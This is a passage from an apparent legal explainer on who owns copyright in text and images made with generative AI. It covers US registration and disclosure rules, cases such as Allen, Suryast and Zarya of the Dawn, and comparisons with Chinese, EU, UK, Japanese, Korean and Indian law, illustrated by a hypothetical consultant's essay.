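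Allen also argued that copyright has long protected happy accidents. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a federal appeals court remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might make an unplanned change to a picture, then adopt it and copyright it. The government replies that the change still came from the copyist's hand. It doesn't follow that a person can adopt what someone or something else has made.

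The government's argument also relies on the role of chance. Its brief describes twelve images that Midjourney produced from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All twelve showed a green pitcher shaped like an owl, but their shapes, shades of green and eye colours differed. The government argues that if one prompt leads to so many different pictures, the person who typed it can't have determined what any of them looked like.

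This argument is weaker than it appears. Midjourney lets users fix the "seed", the number from which it starts generating an image, and then produces nearly the same picture each time. A user who did this would get nearly the same owl twice but still would not have controlled how its eyes looked. Jackson Pollock could not have dripped the same painting twice, yet he is still considered the author of his work. The Copyright Office itself says that authorship depends on how much control the person had, not on whether the result was predictable.

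### Control

Allen has a better argument about control, because the law requires so little of photographers. A tourist who takes a snapshot makes a few quick choices and usually gets a copyright. Allen chose a scene, a style and a composition, so it seems odd that he should get no copyright in the generated image.

The Copyright Office answers that a photographer doesn't own everything in the photograph. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), which concerned a photograph of a man carrying his daughter piggyback near a church, the court held that the photographer's copyright didn't cover the pose, the clothes or the church. On this reasoning, even a court that accepted the camera analogy might give Allen copyright only in the visual details he had specified. Because he won't disclose his prompts, nobody can tell what those are.

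The government's evidence about control is also becoming outdated. Much of it comes from Midjourney's own documentation, where the company warned that a user who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake. The government accepts in its brief that the case doesn't concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. It also notes that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. A chatbot, by contrast, normally receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so the fortieth request can change a draft that the user has already read and partly shaped.

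Whether the user is an author depends on how many choices an instruction leaves to whoever carries it out, not on how closely they follow it. The programmers in *Payday* presumably understood their instructions very well, but the woman who gave those instructions still wasn't an author. A twenty-word request for a thousand-word essay leaves almost all of the choices to the model.

The position is less clear for a user who specifies nearly everything. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* criticizes the Office for never fully explaining why highly detailed prompts and extensive refinement would still not give a user enough influence. That criticism seems fair, especially for text, because a prompt for an essay can contain sentences that appear unchanged in the output, whereas a written description of a painting always leaves its appearance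 up to the model.

Allen's case may not settle how much human work is enough. The court can decide for itself what the Copyright Act means by "author", but it will defer to the Office's findings about how Midjourney worked unless the evidence clearly fails to support them. A ruling for the Office could therefore mean only that this user did not control this program in 2022. The government says that if Allen wins, the court should have the Office reconsider his application rather than order it to register the picture.

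### Suryast and the claimant's own photograph

Ankit Sahni's case may be more useful to writers, because he started with his own work, a photograph he had taken. He gave it to an AI painting app called RAGHAV and told the app to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In December 2023 the Copyright Office's Review Board upheld a refusal to register the result, called *Suryast*, finding that he had too little creative control over how the app produced it. In May 2026 news came that he had sued the Office through his company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises.

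Sahni's contribution is clear, whereas people have to guess at Allen's. Sahni used his own photograph, which is the kind of work that *Sarony* protects, and he kept his copyright in it when he put it through an app. The dispute is about how much of the photograph has to survive in the output. The Copyright Office distinguishes *Suryast* from Kashtanova's roses because Kashtanova's drawing was clearly visible in the finished image and Sahni's photograph was not.

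That distinction is sensible in principle but may be hard to apply. A style filter changes colours and brushwork across the whole picture but can leave the photographer's composition intact. If viewers can still see the framing Sahni chose, he has a fair claim to it, but not to the swirls, which the app added in imitation of Van Gogh.

The same problem arises when a writer asks a chatbot to polish a draft. If the consultant writes the essay herself and the model corrects the grammar, nearly all her expression survives and the essay is hers. If she asks for a rewrite in the style of Hemingway and the model replaces every sentence, the result may contain only her ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When the changes fall between these two cases, a competitor who copies the polished version also copies whatever remains of her own sentences, and she can object to that even if she can't claim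 the rest.

### One essay, three ways

The consultant could have produced her essay in at least three ways, and she would own something different each time.

In the first version, she types "Write a 1,000-word essay on why large projects run late" and publishes the answer. She almost certainly owns no copyright in it, because she supplied only a topic and a length, which are ideas, and the words, examples and order came from the model. Generating five essays and publishing the best one would make no difference. As far as copyright is concerned, the competitor can copy the full text.

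In the second version, she spends an afternoon on forty rounds of prompting and never edits the text herself. The number of rounds matters less than what she typed in each one.

| What she typed | Rounds | What she can claim |
|---|---|---|
| General requests, such as "make it livelier" or "try another opening" | 28 | Nothing |
| Specific changes to the structure, such as "put the section on staffing before the one on budgets" | 8 | Possibly the order of the sections |
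| Sentences of her own for the model to insert | 4 | Those sentences |

The general requests are like the instructions in *Payday*. The sentences are hers because she wrote them and a reader can see them in the essay. It is uncertain whether the changes to the structure are hers. The Office says that prompts alone don't give enough control, but that tools for editing particular parts of an output can let users control the selection and placement of creative elements. It mentions ChatGPT's canvas, where a user can mark a passage and say how it should change. A model that moves a section exactly where she says acts much like the printer in *Andrien*, so she has a reasonable argument that the order is hers, provided that it is creative rather than obvious.

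Her copyright would still cover only her four sentences and perhaps her arrangement of the sections. She could object if a competitor copied the whole essay, but the competitor could probably use the rest after deleting those sentences and reordering the sections.

In the third version, she asks the model for a draft and rewrites it by hand. She replaces the model's claim that "poor coordination often leads to costly delays" with a description of a hospital project where the electricians arrived four months before there were any walls to wire. She cuts two sections, reorders the rest and rewrites most of the remaining sentences. She is the author of the new passages, and of the arrangement if it is creative, but not of any sentence she left as the model wrote it, even one that sits between two of her own.

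The more she rewrites, the more she owns, but her ownership isn't proportional to the number of words she changes. Replacing "large" with "big" throughout the essay could change fifty words without giving her any copyright, because the changes aren't creative, while one new paragraph about the hospital would be protected on its own. If she rewrites so thoroughly that only the model's ideas remain, she owns the essay much as if she had written it from scratch.

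She should save the model's draft, even if it is embarrassing. The competitor's lawyers will want to know which sentences she wrote, and in a year she may not remember.

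## Registering and enforcing a copyright in partly generated work

A consultant who writes part of a text and generates the rest with a language model owns the copyright in her own passages as soon as she saves them, without filing anything. She needs to register only if she wants to enforce her copyright in an American court. When she registers, she has to tell the Copyright Office that a model wrote some of the text.

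### What registration adds

The owner of a US work can't sue for infringement in federal court until the Copyright Office has either registered the work or refused to. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that a pending application isn't enough, so an owner who applies only after somebody copies her work may be unable to sue while the copies sell. The Office will expedite an application for a fee, currently $800 on top of the ordinary one.

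If the Office refuses, she can still sue, and the judge is free to disagree with the Office about whether she is an author.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Proposed Schedule and Analysis of Copyright Fees* (2026) describes two further advantages of registering early. A certificate dated before publication, or within five years after it, is prima facie evidence, so the court presumes that the copyright is valid and the facts in the certificate are true unless the other side shows otherwise. Timely registration also lets the owner claim statutory damages and legal fees, without which a suit over one article would usually cost more than the owner could recover. Foreign authors can sue without registering, but many register anyway to get these advantages.

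### What she has to disclose

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. Applicants don't have to exclude AI-generated content that is de minimis.

The U.S. Copyright Office explained how to draw that line in a 2023 webinar, *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*. An applicant should ask whether the generated material would qualify for copyright if a person had written it. Since *Feist* requires so little creativity, a few lines may qualify. In one invented example, a children's author has a model write two lines each of the six or seven times he gets stuck on a rhyme. He has to exclude those lines from his claim, although there are at most fourteen. By contrast, a publisher that uses AI to check grammar,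 number the pages and build a table of contents doesn't have to disclose it. Neither does a novelist who asks a model for plot ideas and character names but writes every sentence herself.

These examples don't quite cover a writer who has a chatbot polish her whole draft, but she can still apply the same question by imagining that a human editor had made the changes. She doesn't need to mention corrected commas in the application, because an editor couldn't claim copyright in them. If the model rewrote whole paragraphs, she should exclude that text from her claim, because an editor who had done the same probably could claim copyright in it.

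The disclosure can be very short. The Office doesn't want a list of every use of AI. An applicant who isn't sure what to write can state only that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact her if it needs to know more.

Some authors can register the version they wrote before using a model. If a novelist writes in Spanish and has AI translate the book into English, the Copyright Office advises registering the Spanish text. She can't register the translation, because no human wrote it. But anyone who copies the translation also copies the Spanish novel, so she can sue for infringement of the novel.

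### Which form to use, and the fees

The cheapest form, the Single Application, is for one work by one author who also owns it. It has no field for excluding material, so a writer with more than a trivial amount of generated text must use the Standard Application. This will affect many authors. In a survey by the Authors Guild (2026), a writers' association, over 63% of the 422 members who had registered something in the past ten years had used the Single Application.

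| Service | Fee now | Fee from January 5, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Single Application | $45 | $55 |
| Standard Application | $65 | $85 |
| Online correction of an earlier registration | $100 | $85 |
| Expedited handling, added to the ordinary fee | $800 | $1,100 |

Disclosing generated text now adds $20 to the fee for an author who could otherwise have used the cheaper form, and will add $30 under the new fees. The current fees for the two applications are on the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fees* page. The Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026) gives the starting date for the new fees, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) confirms that the final rule sets the Standard Application at $85. The other new figures are those the Office sent to Congress in July 2026.

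### What the Office has registered

Disclosing generated material rarely leads to a refusal. By June 2023 the Copyright Office had seen fewer than 100 applications that it knew involved such material, and it registered most of them with the generated parts excluded. By May 2025 it had issued over a thousand registrations in which applicants disclaimed generated material, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

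The Office first registered Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* as a whole, without knowing that Midjourney had made the pictures. The replacement registration covers only the text and the arrangement, and the law firm Fish & Richardson notes that it expressly excludes the generated artwork. A competitor could print one of the pictures on a poster but couldn't reprint the dialogue or the whole comic.

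Elisa Shupe used ChatGPT to generate the text of the book *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*. The US Copyright Office refused the first application. After Shupe appealed, it registered the book in April 2024, but only for the selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated text. Reprinting the whole book would infringe that copyright. Copying one paragraph probably wouldn't, and it is hard to say how many paragraphs someone could copy before they had taken Shupe's arrangement.

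Kent Keirsey's "A Single Piece of American Cheese" is a picture made entirely of generated material. Ladhani (2026), in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, calls it the first such image the Copyright Office has registered. Keirsey started from a text prompt and then reworked the picture piece by piece. The Office first refused to register it, but reversed its decision in January 2025 after Keirsey argued that the work showed human selection, coordination and arrangement. The registration covers how Keirsey combined the pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

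Ladhani thinks the claim would probably have failed if Keirsey had told the model to make the changes instead of making them by hand. The two are hard to separate here, because Keirsey worked largely by inpainting, in which a person marks an area of a picture and has the model fill it again. The model drew each new piece, but Keirsey decided where it went and whether to keep it. A writer who marks a paragraph, has a chatbot replace it and keeps the third attempt is doing something similar, though a court might find less creativity in the order of paragraphs in an ordinary report.

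These registrations don't guarantee that the copyrights would hold up in court. Examiners mostly rely on what applicants tell them, and the Office leaves judges to decide whether a copyist has taken anything protected.

### Registering a 60,000-word book

Suppose the consultant turns her essay into a 60,000-word book. Each of its twelve chapters ends with a 1,000-word account of a famous project that ran late. A chatbot wrote forty such accounts, and she picked twelve, matched each one to a chapter's argument and printed them unchanged. The chatbot therefore wrote 12,000 of the book's words, and she wrote the other 48,000.

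She has to exclude the accounts, since any one of them would easily qualify for copyright if a person had written it. It doesn't matter that they make up only a fifth of the book. Her Standard Application could read as follows.

| Field | What she enters |
|---|---|
| Author | Her own name, and not the chatbot's or its provider's |
| Author Created | Text written by the author; selection, coordination and arrangement of that text with AI-generated text |
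| Material Excluded | Some text generated by artificial intelligence |
| New Material Included | The same wording as under Author Created |
| Note to Copyright Office (optional) | The model wrote the project accounts at the ends of the chapters |

The online system returns an error if she fills in only one of the two fields about excluded and new material. She must also send the Office the complete book, including the 40 pages she isn't claiming.

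If she had rewritten some of the accounts, she could add "revisions to AI-generated text" to her claim. The webinar gives the same advice for Garrett, another invented author, whose novel consists of messages between a human and an AI. Garrett wrote the human's messages and had a model write the AI's, some of which he edited. His registration would cover his own text and his edits, but not the model's sentences that he left unchanged.

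She could instead register her 48,000 words before adding the accounts. She could then use the Single Application and wouldn't have to exclude anything, but the registration wouldn't cover her choice and placement of the accounts.

### What a copyist can take

If a competitor reprints three of the chatbot's accounts, the consultant has no copyright claim, because she excluded that text from her registration and wouldn't own it even if she had included it. If the competitor takes all twelve in the same order, she could argue that it copied her selection, unless she just picked the twelve longest.

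If the competitor copies a chapter without the account at the end, she has an ordinary infringement claim. The generated pages elsewhere in the book don't weaken her copyright in the pages she wrote.

If the competitor copies the entire book, it infringes her copyright in the 48,000 words and probably in the arrangement. The other 12,000 words add nothing to her claim, but they don't reduce the range of statutory damages, because the book still counts as one work. They could matter if she claims the competitor's profits instead. An infringer can subtract any profit it proves came from something other than the copyrighted material. A competitor that made $10,000 might argue that $2,000 came from the generated fifth of the book. She could answer that readers bought the book for her advice and hardly cared about the accounts.

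She could ask the court to stop the competitor from selling its copy. But copyright law would not stop the competitor from publishing a booklet of a few of the accounts a month later.

The example is simple because the generated text sits in separate blocks. If the model's 12,000 words were instead scattered through the book, a sentence or two at a time, a competitor could hardly copy a page without taking some of her writing. The certificate wouldn't show which sentences were free to use, because the exclusion only mentions "some text". That would help deter copying, but if the case went to court, she would have to show which sentences were hers.

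### What happens if she hides the generated text

The main risk of not excluding generated text from a copyright application is that the registration fails when the author tries to enforce the copyright. Some authors will still be tempted to leave the exclusion out, since the Copyright Office can't easily tell who wrote a paragraph.

Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a mistake in the application invalidates the registration only if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The judge must ask the head of the Office whether it would have refused.

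In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court interpreted the first condition. Unicolors, a fabric company, had won a jury verdict against H&M for copying a design. H&M argued that the registration was invalid because Unicolors had wrongly put 31 designs into one application. The Court held that an honest mistake about the law excuses an applicant just as an honest mistake about the facts does. An applicant who deliberately avoids learning the truth is not excused.

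An author who honestly didn't know that she had to disclose generated text could therefore keep her registration. That defence gets harder to believe each year, because the Office announced the rule in March 2023. The Court also said that judges needn't accept a claim of ignorance automatically, and can consider how complicated the rule was and the applicant's experience. A novelist registering her first book could claim ignorance more convincingly than a publisher that files fifty applications a year.

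The second condition gives the consultant a better argument. If she had disclosed the chatbot's 12,000 words, the Office would almost certainly have registered the book anyway, with those words excluded. The competitor would answer that the Office refuses applicants who won't exclude generated material, as it refused Jason Allen. Much may depend on whether the Office tells the judge it would have rejected her application as written or asked her to correct it. Someone who claimed to have written a book that came entirely from a model has no such argument, because the Office would have refused to register it either way.

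If the court disregards her registration, she still owns the copyright in her 48,000 words, but she can't continue the suit on that certificate. She could file a new, correct registration, but it would normally come too late for statutory damages or legal fees over copying that had already begun.

The Office can also act without a lawsuit. It learned about the images in *Zarya of the Dawn* after Kashtanova announced on social media that the Office had registered the AI artwork. It asked for an explanation, cancelled the registration and issued the narrower one. When a work mixes human and generated material, the Office may instead add a note to the record clarifying what the claim covers.

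Knowingly misstating a material fact in an application is also a crime under section 506(e), with a fine of up to $2,500. Prosecutions seem to be very rare, so for most authors losing statutory damages is the more serious threat.

An author who left something out of her application can correct it. If the application is still pending, she should contact the Office, which will add a note for the examiner. If the Office has already registered the work, she can file a supplementary registration that describes her own contribution and excludes the rest. The original certificate stays on the record with its own date, and if she later sues, a court decides which of the two dates applies. She should therefore file the correction before a dispute starts, even though the fee falls by $15 in January.

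### What a defendant can ask to see

An author who conceals her AI use from the Office may still have to reveal it in a lawsuit. During discovery, when each side can make the other hand over evidence, a defendant can ask how she wrote the book.

Midjourney has requested information about how Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. use AI, as part of the studios' copyright suit against it. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered the studios to produce some data on that use, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests, finding that they sought irrelevant material or protected work product, which generally means material prepared for litigation.

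The order doesn't show that using AI weakened the studios' copyrights. Darth Vader and Superman are decades older than Midjourney, so an image generator could not have created them. The consultant's competitor would have a much stronger reason to ask about her use of AI, because the answer determines which pages she owns. The limits in the order would probably also help the consultant less, because work-product protection is unlikely to cover chats she had while writing the book, which were not preparation for a lawsuit. She could still object to a demand for every conversation she has had with a chatbot.

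### Records worth keeping

The Copyright Office doesn't ask an author for records of her writing process when she applies to register a work, but she may need them to answer the Office's questions or to prove her case in court. The most useful record is a dated copy of her manuscript from before she added any generated text. With that, she can show that a passage is hers without explaining how she used the chatbot.

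She should save the drafts outside her chatbot account, in case the provider deletes them or closes the account. If she edited a draft, a version with tracked changes will show which words she added. Of the forty project accounts, she should keep the 28 she rejected and a short note on why she chose the other 12, since her claim to the selection depends on that choice. Highlighting the generated passages in a copy of the final book would take perhaps an hour while she still remembers which they are.

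A writer who heavily reworks generated text on screen could record some of the sessions. Keirsey gave the Office a time-lapse video of the picture being made, which showed choices that were not visible in the finished image.

These records can also hurt her, because the competitor will use them if they show that the model wrote a chapter she claimed as her own. She still can't delete them once she expects a lawsuit, because a judge can punish her for destroying evidence. If she deleted them to keep the competitor from using them, the judge can also tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to her.

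## Ownership of AI-assisted work in China, Europe and elsewhere

The records that the consultant keeps for an American court could be even more useful to her in China. Chinese courts have accepted that a person can become the author of an image by prompting a model, which the U.S. Copyright Office denies. But since 2025, Chinese courts have rejected claims from people who couldn't show how they made the image. A German court has refused copyright in logos made by prompting alone, including one made with a very long prompt. In the UK, a 1988 statute may give the consultant copyright even in text with no human author, though the government wants to remove that protection.

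Most of these rulings concern pictures, so a writer has to work out what they would mean for text.

### Tencent's stock market report

Two Chinese courts reached different results on machine-made text in 2019. The Beijing Internet Court held that reports generated automatically by software were not works because only a natural person can create a work, according to Akin Gump's *Court Recognizes Copyright in AI-Generated Work* (2023).

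That December, a court in Shenzhen ruled the other way in *Tencent v. Yingxun*. Tencent's Dreamwriter software had written a short report on the Shanghai stock market, and Yingxun had reposted it on its website. The software ran for about two minutes without human intervention, but the court looked at what Tencent's staff had done beforehand. Mondaq's *AI Generated Content Chinese Courts Shifting Views on Copyright* explains that they had chosen the types of data, the conditions that would trigger an article, the templates and the language materials. The court treated these choices as creative and awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan, a little over $200.

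The ruling is of limited help to a chatbot user. Tencent's staff chose the templates and language that Dreamwriter used, so readers could see some of those choices in the finished report. The consultant made no such choices when she asked for an essay on late projects.

### *Li v. Liu*

The leading Chinese case on prompts is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023). In February 2023 Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman at dusk, and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. A few days later Liu used it to illustrate a poem on another site, without the watermark that identified Li's account. Li sued for 5,000 yuan and an apology.

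Li gave the court a video that recreated the picture step by step. Li chose a model, listed what the picture should and should not show, and set values such as the number of processing steps and the seed. After seeing the first picture, Li reduced the influence of an add-on model, then changed the seed by one, then added a few more words, including "shy" and "cool pose". Liu had copied the fourth picture.

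Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (2024) reports that Li used over 150 prompts. These were words and short phrases, so the figure isn't comparable with Jason Allen's 624 attempts. Most described things to avoid in the image, such as missing fingers, and Li had copied nearly all of those from an online forum.

The court accepted that the model had drawn the lines and colours. It still held that Li was the author, because Li had designed the figure through the prompts, arranged the composition through the settings and kept adjusting both until satisfied with the picture. It compared the model to a camera, which also reduced the work people have to do without ending copyright in pictures.

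The judges also considered the U.S. Copyright Office's comparison of a user to a client who commissions a painter. They agreed that the painter is normally the author, but concluded that only Li could have made the creative choices because a model, unlike a painter, has no will of its own. That conclusion is doubtful, because a model without a will still determines where each line goes, and a user doesn't become the author just because nobody else could be.

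Chinese scholars have criticised the court's reasoning too. Zhang Jinping, in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* (2025), objects that a camera mechanically records what the photographer had in mind, while a model transforms it. Zhang would protect output only if the user had enough control for their original idea to be an effective cause of the final expression, and had records to prove it. The court also argued that protection would encourage people to create with new tools. Wan Yong and Li Yalan reply in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026) that copyright law doesn't need to give the AI industry extra incentives, and that elaborate instructions don't necessarily make the result original.

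Li won 500 yuan, about $70, and an apology that Liu had to keep online for at least 24 hours. That sum is the minimum Chinese law allows when neither the loss nor the profit can be calculated, and the maximum is 5 million yuan.

### When the records are missing

Courts in Changshu and Wuhan followed similar reasoning, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), and protected images whose makers had repeatedly revised their prompts and settings, but claimants in later cases began to lose.

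*A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the first of these defeats, in Zhangjiagang in March 2025. A designer had used Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, and posted them with her prompt to attract a manufacturer. One company discussed a licence, but the talks failed. The defendants then used her prompt to generate similar pictures, modified them and sold chairs based on them. She sought 200,000 yuan but was awarded nothing. She had entered one prompt and changed nothing afterwards, had no adequate record of a creative process, and could not get Midjourney to produce the same pictures again. She also lost her appeal.

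The court was right to ask what she had contributed, but her failure to regenerate the pictures is weak evidence on that question. A novelist who rewrote a lost chapter from memory would not produce the same sentences either. Li could recreate an image exactly because Stable Diffusion lets users fix the model, the settings and the seed. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't do that, however carefully they direct the text.

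A second claimant lost for lack of original records. In the cat pendant case, which the Beijing Internet Court publicised in September 2025, a designer named Zhou accused a former business partner of using an AI-generated picture of a crystal cat without permission. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* reports that Zhou had no logs from the original creation process and instead offered a simulation made during the lawsuit. Zhou had made it using the software's function for describing a picture in words, so its prompts were not the original ones. The court rejected the evidence, and an appeals court agreed. One judge advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and successive versions, with a record of what they selected and changed.

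Claimants can't rely on owning their prompts instead if the prompts are too simple. In November 2025 a Shanghai court considered six sets of prompts for fantasy illustrations of jellyfish, mushrooms and koi in the style of Alphonse Mucha (National Law Review, *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court*, 2026). According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, the court held that unstructured, list-like prompts are only ideas. A prompt that contains a finished paragraph should be treated differently, because the paragraph is still expression when its author types it into a prompt.

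Despite these defeats, Chinese courts still protect some AI-assisted work. Rouse's *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (2026) reports that a Guangzhou court sentenced two people for recording and reselling more than 1,700 AI-generated short dramas, and accepted that copyright can cover such works when people put significant intellectual effort into them. The news report *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026) describes a civil case in Wuhan in which the court held a company liable for copying a 47-episode AI-assisted drama. The company had copied the drama the day after its release, changed the title and added advertisements.

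None of these decisions binds other Chinese courts as an American precedent would. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such opinions carry great practical authority, although they aren't legislation. But the court left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright at all. An Ranran's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) quotes a commentary by the court's own officials, who found views too divided on whether such content meets the legal definition of a work.

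### The European test

In the European Union, copyright protects a work if it is "the author's own intellectual creation". According to the EU's Court of Justice, the work must reflect the author's personality through free and creative choices. If technical requirements or rules left no room for such choices, copyright does not protect the result. In *Painer* (2011), the court held that a portrait photograph can pass this test because the photographer chooses the background, pose, lighting and framing.

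The Municipal Court in Prague was probably the first European court to apply the test to a generated image, in October 2023. A man had asked DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for a picture of two people signing a contract in a Prague office, with only their hands showing. A law firm copied the picture from his website, and he sued. The court held that a program can't be an author. It also held that the man had not proved he was the author, since his only evidence was his own statement. It added that a prompt of this kind describes at most the theme of a picture. The ruling leaves open whether someone with better evidence of creative choices could win.

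Italy has legislated a similar principle. Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, amends the copyright statute so that it protects works "of human ingenuity", including those made with AI tools, provided they result from the author's intellectual work. The law doesn't specify how much intellectual work is enough, so judges will have to decide case by case.

### The Munich logos

The most detailed European ruling so far is *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), issued in February by a local court in Munich (AG München). It concerns three logos that a man had made with an AI image generator for his website. An acquaintance copied them onto his own site. The two had already argued about whether such images could have copyright, and the judge suspected they were litigating partly out of academic interest, but let the case go ahead.

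The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who checks and corrects the stone after each blow. He had worked on each logo differently, so the case is a useful test of how far prompting can support a claim of ownership.

To generate an image of a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, one user typed a two-line prompt asking for something simple but unusual. The judge found no creative choice in the prompt.

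He had written and tested a 1,700-character prompt for a logo showing an envelope in front of a building with columns. The judge found most of the prompt too general to indicate what the logo would look like. He had asked for a design that was "modern, minimal, and distinctly original", and where he was more specific, he often gave the model options, such as waves, rays or concentric circles. The judge thought the prompt was no different from a written brief for a human designer.

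For a handshake combined with a bell, he chose one of four suggestions and asked for a series of changes. Some corrected the model's mistakes, such as fingers of the wrong colour. Others, such as "make the bell look more artistic", left the meaning of "artistic" to the model. He also specified the skin colour of each hand and which one had a sleeve, but the judge considered this a minor influence on a design the model had largely determined.

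The judge accepted that a person could own the copyright in an image made through prompts, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominated the output so much that the whole could count as that person's own original creation. The claimant has to prove this, and time, diligence and a paid subscription don't help the claim. Potter Clarkson's *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright* suggests that the claimant might have done better under a test that rewarded skill and labour.

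Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author* calls this the first German ruling on whether a person who writes prompts can be the author of the output. It comes from a lowest-level court, so other judges needn't follow it. The requirement that the prompts dominate the whole output is also poorly suited to text. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract can be protected if it expresses its author's intellectual creation. A writer who adds a paragraph of her own to a generated article should therefore own that paragraph, even though the model generated the rest.

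### The UK's author by statute

Another reason for the Chinese court's silence, according to An's article, is that no country had yet made a rule on copyright in AI output. The UK has arguably had one since 1988. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts 50 years, whereas copyright in a human author's work normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

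The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, says that this person will usually be the one who typed the prompt. But in *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the best-known case on the section, which concerned video games based on pool, the judge held that the programmer had made the arrangements for the images on the screen and the player had not. By analogy, an AI company might claim copyright in its users' output. Such a dispute is unlikely, since OpenAI told the government that it doesn't claim copyright in output.

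More seriously, section 9(3) conflicts with another part of the same law. UK copyright protects a literary work only if it is original, and UK courts now use the European test for originality, which the Court of Appeal applied in *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023). Under that test, a text must express an author's creative choices, but section 9(3) applies only if no human author made any. Read strictly, the section could never protect anything. The government thinks a court would be reluctant to conclude this, because Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect, but it admits that nobody knows what an original work without an author would be.

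In the same report, the government proposed removing the protection for computer-generated works. Ministers in 1988 had wanted it to encourage investment in AI, when generating a work was difficult and expensive. The government found little evidence that anyone relies on section 9(3) today. In its online survey, 78% of those who answered the questions on computer-generated works opposed keeping the protection. Until Parliament amends the Act, users in the UK can rely on section 9(3), though they would be unwise to build a business on it. Removing the protection would not affect people who use AI as a tool and supply the creative expression themselves.

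### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance in 2024 that lies between the Chinese and American positions. Under this guidance, detailed instructions that specify creative expression make the user more likely to be the author, while long instructions that contain only ideas do not. The number of attempts doesn't count by itself, but revising the prompt after seeing each result may count.

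The Korea Copyright Commission's guidance is closer to the American approach. The Commission generally refuses to register purely AI-generated material but will register what a person has added or arranged. In 2023 it registered the film *AI Suro's Wife* as a compilation, which protects the selection and arrangement of the generated material but not the individual images.

India's Copyright Act, like the UK's, has a rule for computer-generated works. It defines the author as "the person who causes the work to be created", but Indian courts have hardly tested this rule. India's Copyright Office registered Ankit Sahni's *Suryast* in 2020 with Sahni and the RAGHAV app as co-authors, then sent a notice of withdrawal the following year. The registration is therefore weak evidence of what an Indian court would decide.

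### The rules side by side

| Place | Test | Can prompts alone be enough? | What the user has to show | Leading decision or guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | A person's original intellectual input | Yes, if she refined them and the result reflects her choices | Original prompts, drafts and changes | *Li v. Liu* (2023), tightened by the butterfly chairs and cat pendant rulings (2025) |
| European Union | The author's own intellectual creation | In theory, but not in Prague or Munich | Creative choices that are visible in the output | Munich logos (2026), from a local court |
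| UK, human author | The same test as in the EU | Untested | Which parts express her own choices | *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023), which did not concern AI |
| UK, section 9(3) | Who made the necessary arrangements | Perhaps, if the text can count as original | That she arranged for the model to produce the text | *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006) |
| Japan | The user's creative contribution | Possibly, if they specify expression | The content of her instructions and how she revised them | Agency for Cultural Affairs guidance (2024) |
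| South Korea | Human creative contribution | Generally not | What she added or arranged | Registration of *AI Suro's Wife* (2023) |
| India | Who caused the work to be created | Unclear | Unclear | The Copyright Act, with almost no case law |

### One article under three laws

The consultant made one version of her essay with forty rounds of prompting: 28 general requests such as "make it livelier", eight changes to the structure and four sentences of her own. She has saved dated copies of every prompt and draft. A competitor copies the whole article.

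In China she has a reasonable claim to the whole text. She reacted to each draft and changed it, as Li did, and her saved drafts are the kind of evidence that Zhou lacked. The eight structural changes and the four sentences will help her more than the other 28 prompts, which mostly show that she was still dissatisfied. The competitor will probably ask her to produce the article again from the same prompts. The chatbot will write something different, so she should argue that her dated drafts are better evidence of her choices than a new attempt would be. If she had saved only the final article and reconstructed the prompts afterwards, she would probably lose.

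In Germany, or another EU country whose courts took the Munich approach, the 28 general requests would give her no copyright. "Make it livelier" leaves as much to the model as "make the bell look more artistic" did. She would own her four sentences if they are creative. She might also own the order of the sections, though a judge could dismiss it as a minor change to the model's draft. A competitor who cut those sentences and rearranged the rest could probably publish it. Her records would still be useful because they prove which four sentences are hers.

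In the UK she would have the same ordinary copyright in her sentences, and could also claim the rest under section 9(3), since she arranged for the chatbot to write it. But section 9(3) covers only works without a human author, and the competitor could argue that her contributions make her an author of the article, so the section doesn't apply. She would answer that the court should treat the chatbot's passages separately from hers. If the competitor's argument succeeded, a person who typed one prompt could own more of the result than the consultant, who did far more work. No court seems to have dealt with this.

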